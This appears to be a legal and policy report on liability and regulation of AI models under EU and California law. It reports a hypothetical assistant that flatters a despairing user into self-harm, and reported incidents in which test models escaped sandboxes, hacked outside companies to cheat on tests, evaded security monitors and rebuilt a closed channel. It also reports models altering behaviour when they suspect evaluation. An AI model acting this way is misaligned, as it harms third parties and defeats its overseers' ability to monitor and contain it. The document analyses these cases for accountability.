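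State governments have taken an approach that avoids some of these problems. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for claiming that its products were safe when they were not. The attorneys general cite cases in which ChatGPT allegedly assisted violence or suicide, gave dangerous medical advice or encouraged delusions. They also present the models' sycophancy (their tendency to flatter and agree with users) as a way of making people dependent. A court can compare a company's public statements with how its product behaves without determining which component caused the behaviour. This approach would also work against B if B advertised its assistant as unbiased, but it would be less useful against a supplier that made no promises to the public.

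California's SB 243 also gives injured users a claim against the operator of a companion chatbot, whoever trained the model.

### What changes under the EU directive

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) classifies software as a product by statute, while in California whether software is a product remains the main open question. The directive replaces product liability rules from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date, and no court has applied it yet.

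The directive covers software whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. A recital treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) points out. The directive has no category for AI models, but it defines a component as any tangible or intangible item, or any related digital service, that is part of a product or connected to it. A's model seems to fit that definition whether B downloads the weights or calls them through an API. A court would not have to decide exactly where the model ends, though it might have to under the AI Act. Non-commercial open-source software is exempt, so if A had given its weights away outside any business activity, B, not A, would be liable for defects in them.

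A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* summarises the test. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses, its ability to keep learning, and its effects in combination with other products. According to a recital, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. A chatbot's manufacturer therefore could not defend itself by pointing out that nobody wrote the harmful reply.

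B might instead argue that the reply was only information. The directive excludes information from its definition of a product, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing bad health advice was not a defective product. The argument resembles the one about ideas and expressions in *Garcia*. Defendants will probably try it, but it seems weaker for a chatbot, because the directive expressly covers AI systems and the newspaper's error came from a columnist, not from software.

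These are the main rules on who pays and who has to prove what:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Maker of the finished product (Article 8) | Liable for defects in the product, including those from a component it integrated |
| Maker of a component (Article 8) | Liable if its component was defective and made the finished product defective |
| Component maker's defence (Article 11) | Not liable if it proves that the defect is attributable to the finished product's design or to the product maker's instructions |
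| Several liable companies (Article 12) | The injured person can claim the full amount from any of them |
| Disclosure (Article 9) | Once the claim is plausible, the defendant must hand over the relevant evidence it has, with protection for trade secrets |
| Burden of proof (Article 10) | The claimant must prove defect, damage and causation, with the help of several presumptions |

A court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as required, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. It presumes causation if the damage is typical of the defect. In complex cases, the court also presumes a defect or causation if the claimant shows that it is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it, even after disclosure. According to a recital, the claimant should not have to explain the inner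 workings of an AI system, for example. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

### Harms the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for work. Destruction or corruption of data is covered too, unless the data is used even partly for work. Discrimination and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves. If B's assistant ranks a 58-year-old applicant last because of her age and she loses a year's salary, the directive gives her no claim. If the rejection led to diagnosed depression, she might have a claim, but she would have to persuade a court that fair ranking is part of the safety people can expect from hiring software.

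A second law, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped her. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims based on fault, which could have included discrimination claims. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

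The applicant can still rely on EU employment law. If she shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. But this claim is against Employer C, which knows the least about how the assistant works. C would depend on B for an explanation, and on its contract with B to recover any compensation it pays.

### A fault in A's training

To compare A's and B's liability, the example needs a harm that the directive covers. Suppose B's assistant also answers messages from applicants. One applicant, just rejected again, writes that he sees no way forward. The assistant agrees that his situation is hopeless and encourages him to hurt himself, and he suffers a serious injury. Both companies released their products after 9 December 2026.

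In this version, the cause is in A's training. A rewarded its model for answers that users liked, and the model learned to agree with people even when they were in despair. B added an ordinary system prompt and fine-tuned the model on job applications, neither of which changed this tendency.

B is liable for defects in A's model as well as its own, because it integrated the model into its product. This holds even though B was careful and could not have inspected A's training. The applicant dealt with B's product and had no way of choosing or even identifying B's supplier, which is a reason to hold B liable even though this may seem harsh on a small firm.

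A is liable too if its model was defective and made the assistant defective. A would probably reply that a general-purpose model is not meant to be safe in every product, and that B should have filtered messages from people in crisis. The directive partly supports this argument, because a court has to consider how A presented the model, including its instructions. A clear warning against unsupervised conversations with vulnerable people would therefore help A. A could also argue that the defect lay in the design of the finished product, but A would have to prove this, and the lack of a filter does not mean that B's design, rather than the model, encouraged self-harm. It would be odd for the supplier of a dangerous component to escape liability because every product maker had to protect the public from it.

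A might also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge when it released the model. The directive allows this defence unless a member state has excluded it. The defence would be weak here because developers have known for years that training on user approval can make models sycophantic.

The applicant can claim the whole amount from either company. If B pays, it can try to recover the money from A under national law and their contract, which may cap what A owes. The directive expressly recognises an agreement to waive this recovery when the software supplier was a small firm. A is not small, so B should read the limits on liability in A's standard terms before signing.

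### A fault in B's configuration

Now suppose A's original model reliably directs people in distress to sources of help. B's fine-tuning weakens this behaviour. B also uses a system prompt to instruct the assistant to be sympathetic, never contradict applicants and keep them interested in future vacancies. The applicant receives the same reply as before.

B is liable for a defect in its own product, and nothing about A's model gives B a defence. Whether A is also liable is less clear. A's best argument is that its component was not defective. If that argument failed, A could try to prove that the assistant's defect was attributable to B's design.

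The applicant could respond that the model was too fragile. A sells fine-tuning as a feature and knows that small amounts of it can weaken safety training. Since courts have to consider the foreseeable effects of a product in combination with others, a model that loses its safeguards after routine fine-tuning on job applications might be defective. This argument seems reasonable if B used A's service as A recommended, but much less so if B deliberately removed the safeguards, because hardly any model that a customer can retrain would keep them.

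Under the directive, a manufacturer usually escapes liability if the defect probably arose after it released the product, unless the defect is in software, including an update or a substantial modification, that is still within its control. Control includes changes by others that the manufacturer authorises. Merely making a change technically possible is not consent, according to a recital about connecting other products. A contract that allows B to fine-tune the model goes further than making the change possible. A may therefore be unable to argue that its model was safe when released, and would have to rely on the defence about B's design.

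The release dates could also put the companies under different rules. If A had released its model in November 2026 and B launched the assistant in 2027, the new directive would cover B's assistant, while the older rules would seem to apply to A's model. The older rules also make component manufacturers liable, but it is disputed whether they cover software that is not part of a physical object. A substantial modification of the model after 9 December 2026 could bring A under the new directive.

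### Whether the applicant could tell the two apart

The applicant could not tell from the conversation whether the fault came from A's training or B's configuration, since the harmful reply is the same in both versions. This does not matter for a claim against B, because B is liable either way and the directive's presumptions mean that the applicant may not have to explain how the software went wrong. The cause matters if B cannot afford to pay, if the applicant also sues A, or if B later tries to recover the money.

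The best evidence would come from replaying the conversation with different parts of the assistant in place. An expert would need the log, the system prompt and settings in use that day, any text the assistant retrieved or remembered, B's adapter and the exact version of A's model. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the expert would repeat each test many times. The results might look like these invented figures:

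| Version | Harmful replies per 1,000 runs if A's training is at fault | Harmful replies per 1,000 runs if B's configuration is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| A's original model | 80 | 1 |
| With B's system prompt | 84 | 4 |
| With B's adapter | 78 | 60 |
| Finished assistant | 82 | 75 |

In the right-hand column, A's original model produced one harmful reply and the finished assistant produced 75. The share of harmful replies that B's changes account for is roughly the increase divided by the new total:

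(75 − 1) / 75 ≈ 99%

B's changes then very likely caused the reply the applicant received. If A's original model had produced 40 harmful replies, the share would be (75 − 40) / 75, or about 47%. A's training and B's configuration would then both have contributed substantially, and no test could show which produced this particular reply. The formula also assumes that B's changes did not prevent any harmful replies that A's model would have given.

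The method could also make A's original model look worse than it is, because the conversation before the harmful reply includes replies from B's assistant, and the model might continue in the same tone. The expert could instead start from the beginning and let each version write its own replies, but would then have to guess how the applicant would have responded. It would be sensible to run both tests and see whether the results agree.

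Other evidence could support the comparison. Tests before release in which A found that the model encouraged people in despair would suggest that A was responsible, while messages in which B's staff discussed removing a crisis filter would suggest that B was. A's instructions would show what B knew about the model's limits, and B's test results would show whether B had tried a conversation with someone in despair.

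The applicant needs to get most of this evidence from the companies. The directive requires defendants to disclose the evidence they have, so a claim against B alone might not produce A's original model or test results. This is a practical reason to sue both companies even when B's liability is clear. A may object that its weights are trade secrets, but a court could let an independent expert run the tests on A's servers without giving the applicant a copy of the weights.

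The records might also be gone by the time an injured person sues. They generally have three years, starting when they know about the damage, the defect and which company is responsible, but the AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is only six months. According to a recital, a court can presume a defect if a product lacks a logging function that the law requires, but this does not help if B had the function and lawfully deleted the logs after a year. A may also have retired the relevant version of its model before the claim is filed. An applicant who suspects the assistant caused the harm should therefore, well before filing a claim, save the conversation and ask both companies in writing to preserve their records.

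## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: which laws reach a model under test

The job applicant in the liability example was dealing with a product on sale. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was still testing broke into another company's computers. Laws that take effect when a company releases a product do not easily cover a model under test.

### What happened

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July (Fortune, 2026). On 21 July OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that two models escaped from a test environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet and hacked into Hugging Face to cheat on the test.

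OpenAI's technical report (2026) describes routine testing of the hacking abilities of an "internal-only research model". OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test, and says its product guardrails would have flagged the activity. The research model was the main cause of the intrusion. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, identifies one of the two models involved as Sol, OpenAI's flagship.

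The models got into Hugging Face's production systems to find the test answers. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. The models also attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure and, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), accessed other third-party environments. No injury is known, but OpenAI considers this the most severe activity of its kind it has found from its models.

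### Whether the model was on the EU market

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models normally begin when a provider places a model on the EU market, which Osborne Clarke's consolidated text defines as supplying it there for the first time, for distribution or use, in the course of a commercial activity. OpenAI kept the research model inside the company. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research or development before release, so the research model may not legally have been one, however capable it was. In that case, it could not have been a general-purpose model with systemic risk either.

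Other parts of the Act fit this reading badly. The duty to notify the Commission that a model will cross 10^25 FLOP can arise during training, months before any release. Article 55 also requires providers to assess risks from a model's "development", not only from its sale or use.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separates the question of what a provider must do before releasing a model that the Act covers from the question of whether the Act covers a model that stays inside the company. On this view, if OpenAI later released the research model in the EU, its risk assessment would have to take account of the July test. If OpenAI never released it, there might be no such duty, so the legal importance of the break-in would depend, oddly, on a later business decision.

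The answer could change if OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU by 9 July. OpenAI would then have had Article 55 duties for Sol, and a test of Sol would not have been a pre-release test. The answer could also depend on which pre-training run the research model came from, because under the Commission's life-cycle rule it might count as a version of a model already on sale.

### A test that leaves the laboratory

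Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act if they take place before a model or system is on the market or in service. But the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The conditions in this case were real, because the models spent days attacking another company's live systems.

The AI Act defines "testing in real-world conditions" more narrowly than the phrase suggests, as the temporary testing of an AI *system* for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. OpenAI meant its test to stay isolated and did not intend its models to attack Hugging Face, so a court that followed the wording would probably conclude that the test was still excluded from the Act. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, also thinks the intrusion probably falls outside the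 Act's reporting rules, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers consider such testing outside the Act's reach.

One could object that exempting tests is justified only because a contained test endangers few outsiders. Pistillo makes a similar point about Article 2(6), which exempts AI built and used solely for scientific research. EU chemicals law defines scientific research as work "under controlled conditions", with measures to limit the exposure of people and the environment. If the same idea applied to Article 2(8), a test would lose its exemption once the model escaped. That rule would be sensible, but Article 2(8) does not mention controlled conditions.

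Even if the objection succeeded, it would achieve little by itself. The Act's detailed rules on real-world tests are for high-risk systems, such as Firm B's hiring assistant. If B wanted to try the assistant on Employer C's real applicants before launch, it would need a test plan approved by a national authority, the applicants' informed consent and a way to reverse the assistant's decisions, and it would have to report serious incidents to that authority. These rules do not fit a hacking test of a general-purpose model. Even without the exemption, someone would still have to show that OpenAI's model was on the market.

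### Models that a company uses only internally

Developers often use a new model for their own work before or instead of releasing it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) confirms that the exemption in Recital 97 for purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk.

Pistillo explains how internal use could bring a model under the Act. A company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its "own use in the Union". A model usually needs tools, permissions and an interface to be useful to staff, so it becomes part of a system. Under Recital 97, a provider's own model counts as placed on the market once the provider builds it into a system that is in service. If Firm A gave its unreleased model to its engineers in Paris as a coding assistant, it might therefore have placed the model on the market without selling it to anyone.

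The main counterargument is that Article 2 applies the Act to companies that put *systems* into service, but mentions *models* only in connection with placing them on the market. A recital cannot override an article. Pistillo replies that the Act would then cover a company's weaker internal systems but not its most capable internal models, which pose the greater risk. That is a good reason to prefer the wider reading, though Pistillo accepts that the question is open.

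OpenAI's position therefore depends on what else it did with the research model. If its staff only tested the model, Article 2(8) probably applies. If staff in the EU were already using it for everyday work, the model was in service before the July test, and the exemption might not apply. Calling it a "research model" would not be enough for the Article 2(6) exemption, which Pistillo reads as not covering research aimed at better products.

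### Whether the intrusion was a serious incident

If the Act did cover the model, OpenAI would have had to report any "serious incident" to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition requires one of several harms, from deaths to breaches of fundamental rights, but does not include a cybersecurity breach as such. A search for test answers does not clearly fit any of these harms. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, lists largely the same harms but also covers serious cybersecurity breaches. However, the code is a way of complying with Article 55, so it cannot easily create a duty for a model that the Act leaves out.

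The legal result can also depend on which files a model happens to find. If Firm A's unreleased model broke into Firm B's servers and copied thousands of job applications, the loss of personal data could well breach EU rules on fundamental rights. The same kind of break-in might not be reportable if the server held only software, although it would be equally good evidence of how the model behaves.

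OpenAI's handling of two other incidents leaves the question open. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that in May thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website. The Commission received an incident report about it. But OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), which adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it must be reported.

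### What the AI Office did

Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an unsigned article, quotes a Commission official who said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the public heard of them. Both accounts could be true, since the companies may have told officials privately while members of Parliament learned from the news. Private notice also differs from a formal incident report, which has a deadline and required contents.

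The AI Office could not yet enforce the rules for models when the attack happened, because its powers began on 2 August. Both companies later gave it documents voluntarily. It found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The security questions include whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

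These requests may be more useful than arguing over whether July's events were reportable. OpenAI and Anthropic both have other models on the EU market, so the AI Office can examine how each company manages risk even if Article 2(8) exempts a particular test. A company can be fined just for refusing to answer, a lawyer told The Next Web. But the Office has few people for this work. Stan puts its evaluation unit at 36 people, and Axel Voss, another member of the Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

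### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies more easily to an unreleased model, because a company becomes a frontier developer by training a frontier model, even if it never sells the model. Outsiders cannot confirm that OpenAI's research model exceeded the law's compute threshold, but it probably did. It is less clear whether the intrusion was a "critical safety incident".

Three of SB 53's four definitions of a critical safety incident require harm that apparently did not occur, such as an injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The models' conduct matches the law's description of catastrophic risk, which includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control, but the harm was apparently too small to qualify.

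The remaining definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. There is some evidence for this. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but made less effort to avoid humans. But evading a check is not always deception. Küsters reports that concealment was not the main problem, and that in parts of the test runs the models seemed to recognise that their actions were illegitimate.

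SB 53's exception for deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" probably does not cover OpenAI's test, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer and OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test invites a model to defeat any security it meets. But if every hacking test qualified for the exception, developers would never have to report a model that deceived them and escaped during one.

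The deception must also show a "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase that AGORA's copy of the law does not explain. A model that can break into another company's production systems without help could do much more damage elsewhere. OpenAI could answer that the models acted only to get test answers and that its products have safeguards that the test lacked. It is therefore arguable whether OpenAI had to report.

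It is also unclear whether OpenAI reported the incident, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. If the 15-day reporting period began no later than OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, it ended by 5 August. Hugging Face could have filed its own report, because the state also accepts reports from the public. The reporting form must ask whether an incident was associated with internal use, so the legislature evidently expected that some would be.

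SB 53 could still apply to OpenAI's conduct even if there was no critical safety incident, because the safety framework that a large developer has to follow also covers internal use. Axios reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. If OpenAI's framework promised to investigate such signs, California's Attorney General could sue the company for failing to do so.

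New York's law is not yet in force and uses the same four definitions. Its 2025 bill included a rule on autonomous behaviour that would have fitted this case better, but lawmakers removed it.

### Anthropic's incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The test set-up was therefore more clearly at fault than in OpenAI's case, where the models circumvented the controls that isolated them. Anthropic nevertheless judged its models' behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It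 found no attempt at concealment, so SB 53's deception-based definition does not seem to apply, even though outsiders suffered a similar kind of intrusion. The tests took place in real-world conditions by accident, so they probably do not meet the AI Act's definition of real-world testing any better than the OpenAI models' escape does.

### Fault in the model, the test or the company

OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the intrusion as mainly a security problem, but later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Its remedies include changes to training, better monitoring and a more centralised response to incidents, so it is trying to correct the model, the test environment and the organisation.

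There is evidence for all three. Küsters, summarising a conference talk by OpenAI staff, describes copies of the models sharing what they had found. OpenAI closed the channel they used, but a copy that was still running rebuilt it within two days. The monitoring system failed to catch this, and staff found out through an unrelated outage.

Each legal rule looks for the fault in a different place:

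| Rule | Where it looks for fault | Likely result for the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | How the company manages the risks of a covered model | No duty unless the model counts as being on the market |
| AI Act, Article 2(8) | The test set-up, but mainly what the developer intended | Test probably exempt |
| SB 53, incident reports | The model's conduct and the harm it causes | Arguable, because of the deception definition |
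| SB 53, safety framework | Whether the company kept its own promises | Depends on what OpenAI promised |

None of these rules sets a direct standard for how well a developer must contain a hacking test. The EU code of practice comes closest by requiring sandboxes, though mainly to stop models from copying their own weights.

### Regulating at the point of sale or requiring harm

Küsters attributes the gap to the timing of EU regulation. The most demanding tests of a model's abilities take place before release, so duties that begin at release come too late to cover them. Another explanation is that incident definitions require harm, so a dangerous event that causes none does not count.

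SB 53 helps to separate these explanations because it applies before release, yet it did not clearly require a report. Whether it did depends on whether evading a security check is deception and how much the event increased catastrophic risk, so the main obstacle in California is the definitions. In the EU, the main obstacle is probably timing, because the code's rule on cybersecurity breaches would have fit a model already on the market reasonably well. Removing only the release condition would still leave some doubt in the EU, since the Act's own definition of a serious incident also depends on harm.

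Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how developers should report incidents in pre-release tests, through the code, guidance or a separate mechanism. In aviation, independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified ones. Guidance could encourage reports but could not remove the exemption in Article 2(8), so a binding duty to report would probably need an amendment.

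A duty to report a model's unauthorised entry into systems belonging to someone outside the test would work better than a duty to report all bad behaviour in tests. The broader duty would overwhelm the AI Office, since developers run many tests precisely to find such behaviour. The narrower duty would have covered both OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents, whether or not the models were on sale or deceived anyone, and it would not apply to contained tests.

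It would still depend on somebody noticing. In the German website case, outside researchers found the agents before OpenAI or the AI Office did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what engineers asked their agents to do and what the agents did. Those records would give outsiders more to check, although companies would probably need to remove details that could help other attackers.

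## What developers and regulators test: evidence about a frontier model

Outsiders rarely see the kind of records Delangue wants. Most public evidence about how a frontier model behaves comes from a document its developer writes and publishes at release, such as Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic released this model on 9 November 2026 under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls Fable and Mythos "the same underlying model". Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply for access. Under Sun and colleagues' working definitions, Fable and Mythos are two systems built on one model, and Anthropic wrote one card for both.

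The same weights can perform differently in the two products. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) describes the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which also shared their weights. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, because its cybersecurity filters interfered with unrelated tasks. In July, an outside benchmarking firm had found that a filter in Fable 5 was passing the hardest tasks to a different model, Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's attack tests for version 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. A Fable user may therefore get an answer from a model that the main results in the card do not describe.

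### What the results measure

Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). One of its tests ran the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A sound sandbox would stop every attempt to get out, so testers couldn't see how far the model would go. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

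The fall from 39% is too large to be chance unless Anthropic ran very few scenarios. The gap between 3.1% and 3.3% is weak evidence of a real difference, because Anthropic would have needed about 60,000 independent scenarios per model to establish one that small. The level of the rate is also hard to interpret, because the same weights would presumably have produced a lower rate if the scenarios had made the outside credentials harder to find.

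Mythos 5 did similar things at a different rate in a test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. Both this figure and the 39% apply to the model in a particular set-up, so neither is a general rate at which Mythos 5 oversteps.

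Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the method from the card. An investigator with interpretability tools, which make that activity readable, reviews each transcript from an automated audit. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on whether the model "internally treats the situation as a test" and this affects what it does. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

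This comes closer than the sandbox test to examining the model alone, and nobody could repeat it with ordinary API access. But it leaves out whether the model behaved better because it suspected a test, which is what a regulator would most want to know. Cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect.

The card also covers outside tests of alignment, by AISI, and of capability, by METR (2026). METR recorded its observations on 23 September, using API access and information from Anthropic. It found Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR had tested a snapshot, which it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early", almost seven weeks before the release. If Anthropic kept training the model after that, the findings describe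 weights that no customer uses. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

Other results come from people working with the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise on biological risk with two scenarios. In one, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2, and 14 of 16 said so in the other. The teams also had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributes to "specific product surfaces and tool use" and not necessarily to the model's ability. The exercise therefore tested the participants, the interface and the model together, and a better interface might have improved the results without any change to the model's weights.

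Monitoring of real use gives much lower rates than tests do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the company's monitors found the model overstepping in fewer than 0.01% of completions during internal use. A completion is a single output, while a sandbox scenario can contain many. If a long task takes 200 completions and the model oversteps independently in 0.01% of them, it would overstep in about 2% of such tasks. That is close to the 3.1% from the sandbox test, although the two figures come from different models and count different behaviour.

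The table shows which legal documents could use each result.

| Result | What was under examination | EU Model Report | SB 53 transparency report | File on a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox, 3.1% | The model working as an agent | Yes, on loss of control | Yes, if it is part of the catastrophic risk assessment | Background only |
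| Test awareness linked to a choice, 43% | The network's internal activity | Yes, on how far to trust other tests | Useful, but not clearly required | No |
| METR's assessment of AI research skills | An early snapshot, through an API | Yes, on capabilities | Yes, on the role of outside evaluators | No |
| Exercise on biological risk, 13 and 14 of 16 | People, interface and model together | Yes, on weapons | Yes, on weapons | No |
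| Overstepping in internal use, under 0.01% (version 5.1) | The model inside the company's own systems | Yes, with the safeguards described | Fits the separate summaries on internal use better | No |

The EU column is the fullest because the code of practice covers propensities as well as capabilities. The last column is nearly empty because the documentation for a high-risk system must cover how the system performs for its intended purpose, and Anthropic did not test the model as a hiring assistant. These results don't show how the model ranks job applicants, how it behaves after a customer fine-tunes it, or how recruiters use its rankings after months of routine work.

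Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports on bias, including how even-handed the model is on political prompts. This evidence is closer to Firm B's concerns, but a model can treat two political parties equally and still score older applicants lower because of their age.

### "Model cards" and "system cards"

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card in a 2019 paper as a short document to accompany each trained model. It would list the model's intended uses and its performance for different groups of people, such as women and men. A buyer of a classifier that does one job could learn most of what matters from such a card.

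Developers of general-purpose models later changed the name from "model card" to "system card". OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic called its document for Claude 2 a model card that year, but used "system card" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The newer name suits documents that cover filters, tools and monitoring as well as the model itself.

A system card can report tests of something other than a finished product. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes the subject as "a large language model". For the Opus 5.5 card, it tested the model as an agent in its coding product, Claude Code, and in computer-use settings, but without the additional safeguards it applies in production. Its test of covert influence campaigns used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training, so that refusals would not hide what the model could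 do. These are sensible ways to measure propensity and capability, but a customer would not encounter either set-up.

Calling a document a "model card" or a "system card" has no legal effect in California, where SB 53 lets a developer put its transparency report in either. A reader has to check the set-up of each test, because one card can include results for the bare model, a special version of it and the model inside a product.

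### When the model suspects a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering the possibility is weaker than believing it, and the model may act the same way whether or not it suspects a test. Anthropic asks for this consistency in its constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how its models should behave. But a test in which the model nearly always suspects it is being evaluated is poor evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't.

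Suppose A ran 1,000 tests on such a model. The model would suspect it was being tested in all but about 40 of them. If it misbehaved in 1% of the cases where it had no suspicion, there would be a two-in-three chance that none of those 40 tests showed the misbehavior. The other 960 might all look perfect, and including them in the average would make the evidence seem stronger than it is.

B has the same problem with its assistant, because invented applicants and batches of near-identical CVs look like a test. Unlike A, however, B can replay real applications from Employer C, which look like ordinary work, if data protection law allows it. B can also submit two versions of an application in separate sessions, so that the model can't compare them.

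OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). In addition to using fixed tests, the company monitors models during training and internal use, and runs auditing agents that search for misbehaviour.

Anthropic combines its evidence in a similar way. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its argument on internal monitoring, sandboxes and reviews of code changes as well as tests of the models. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. The 5.2 card assesses alignment risk as a change from the August report, so its rating of "low" depends partly on that report's argument.

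Much of that argument concerns Anthropic's own systems. This focus is reasonable in an assessment of catastrophic risk, because unreleased models and sensitive infrastructure are inside the company, but customers receive the model without the internal monitors. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm less likely from external use than from internal use, though it is also less confident of preventing it. It calls mitigation "likely" for most internal threats and only "somewhat likely" for external use.

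Developers can also use old test records to investigate questions that nobody had raised when the tests ran. After Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched past transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as severe. It covered far more transcripts than people could read, but it relied on Claude to recognise misconduct by Claude models.

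### What the EU has asked for and what it can demand

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal written requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, writes that the "Simple request for information" was more demanding than its title suggests. The Office expected the companies to have worked out whether their models were general-purpose or carried systemic risk, drafted their documentation and appointed a representative. It also expected them to have signed the code of practice or found another way to comply with its three chapters. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

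Answers to such questions show what a company has recorded. If they are not enough to judge compliance, Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks.

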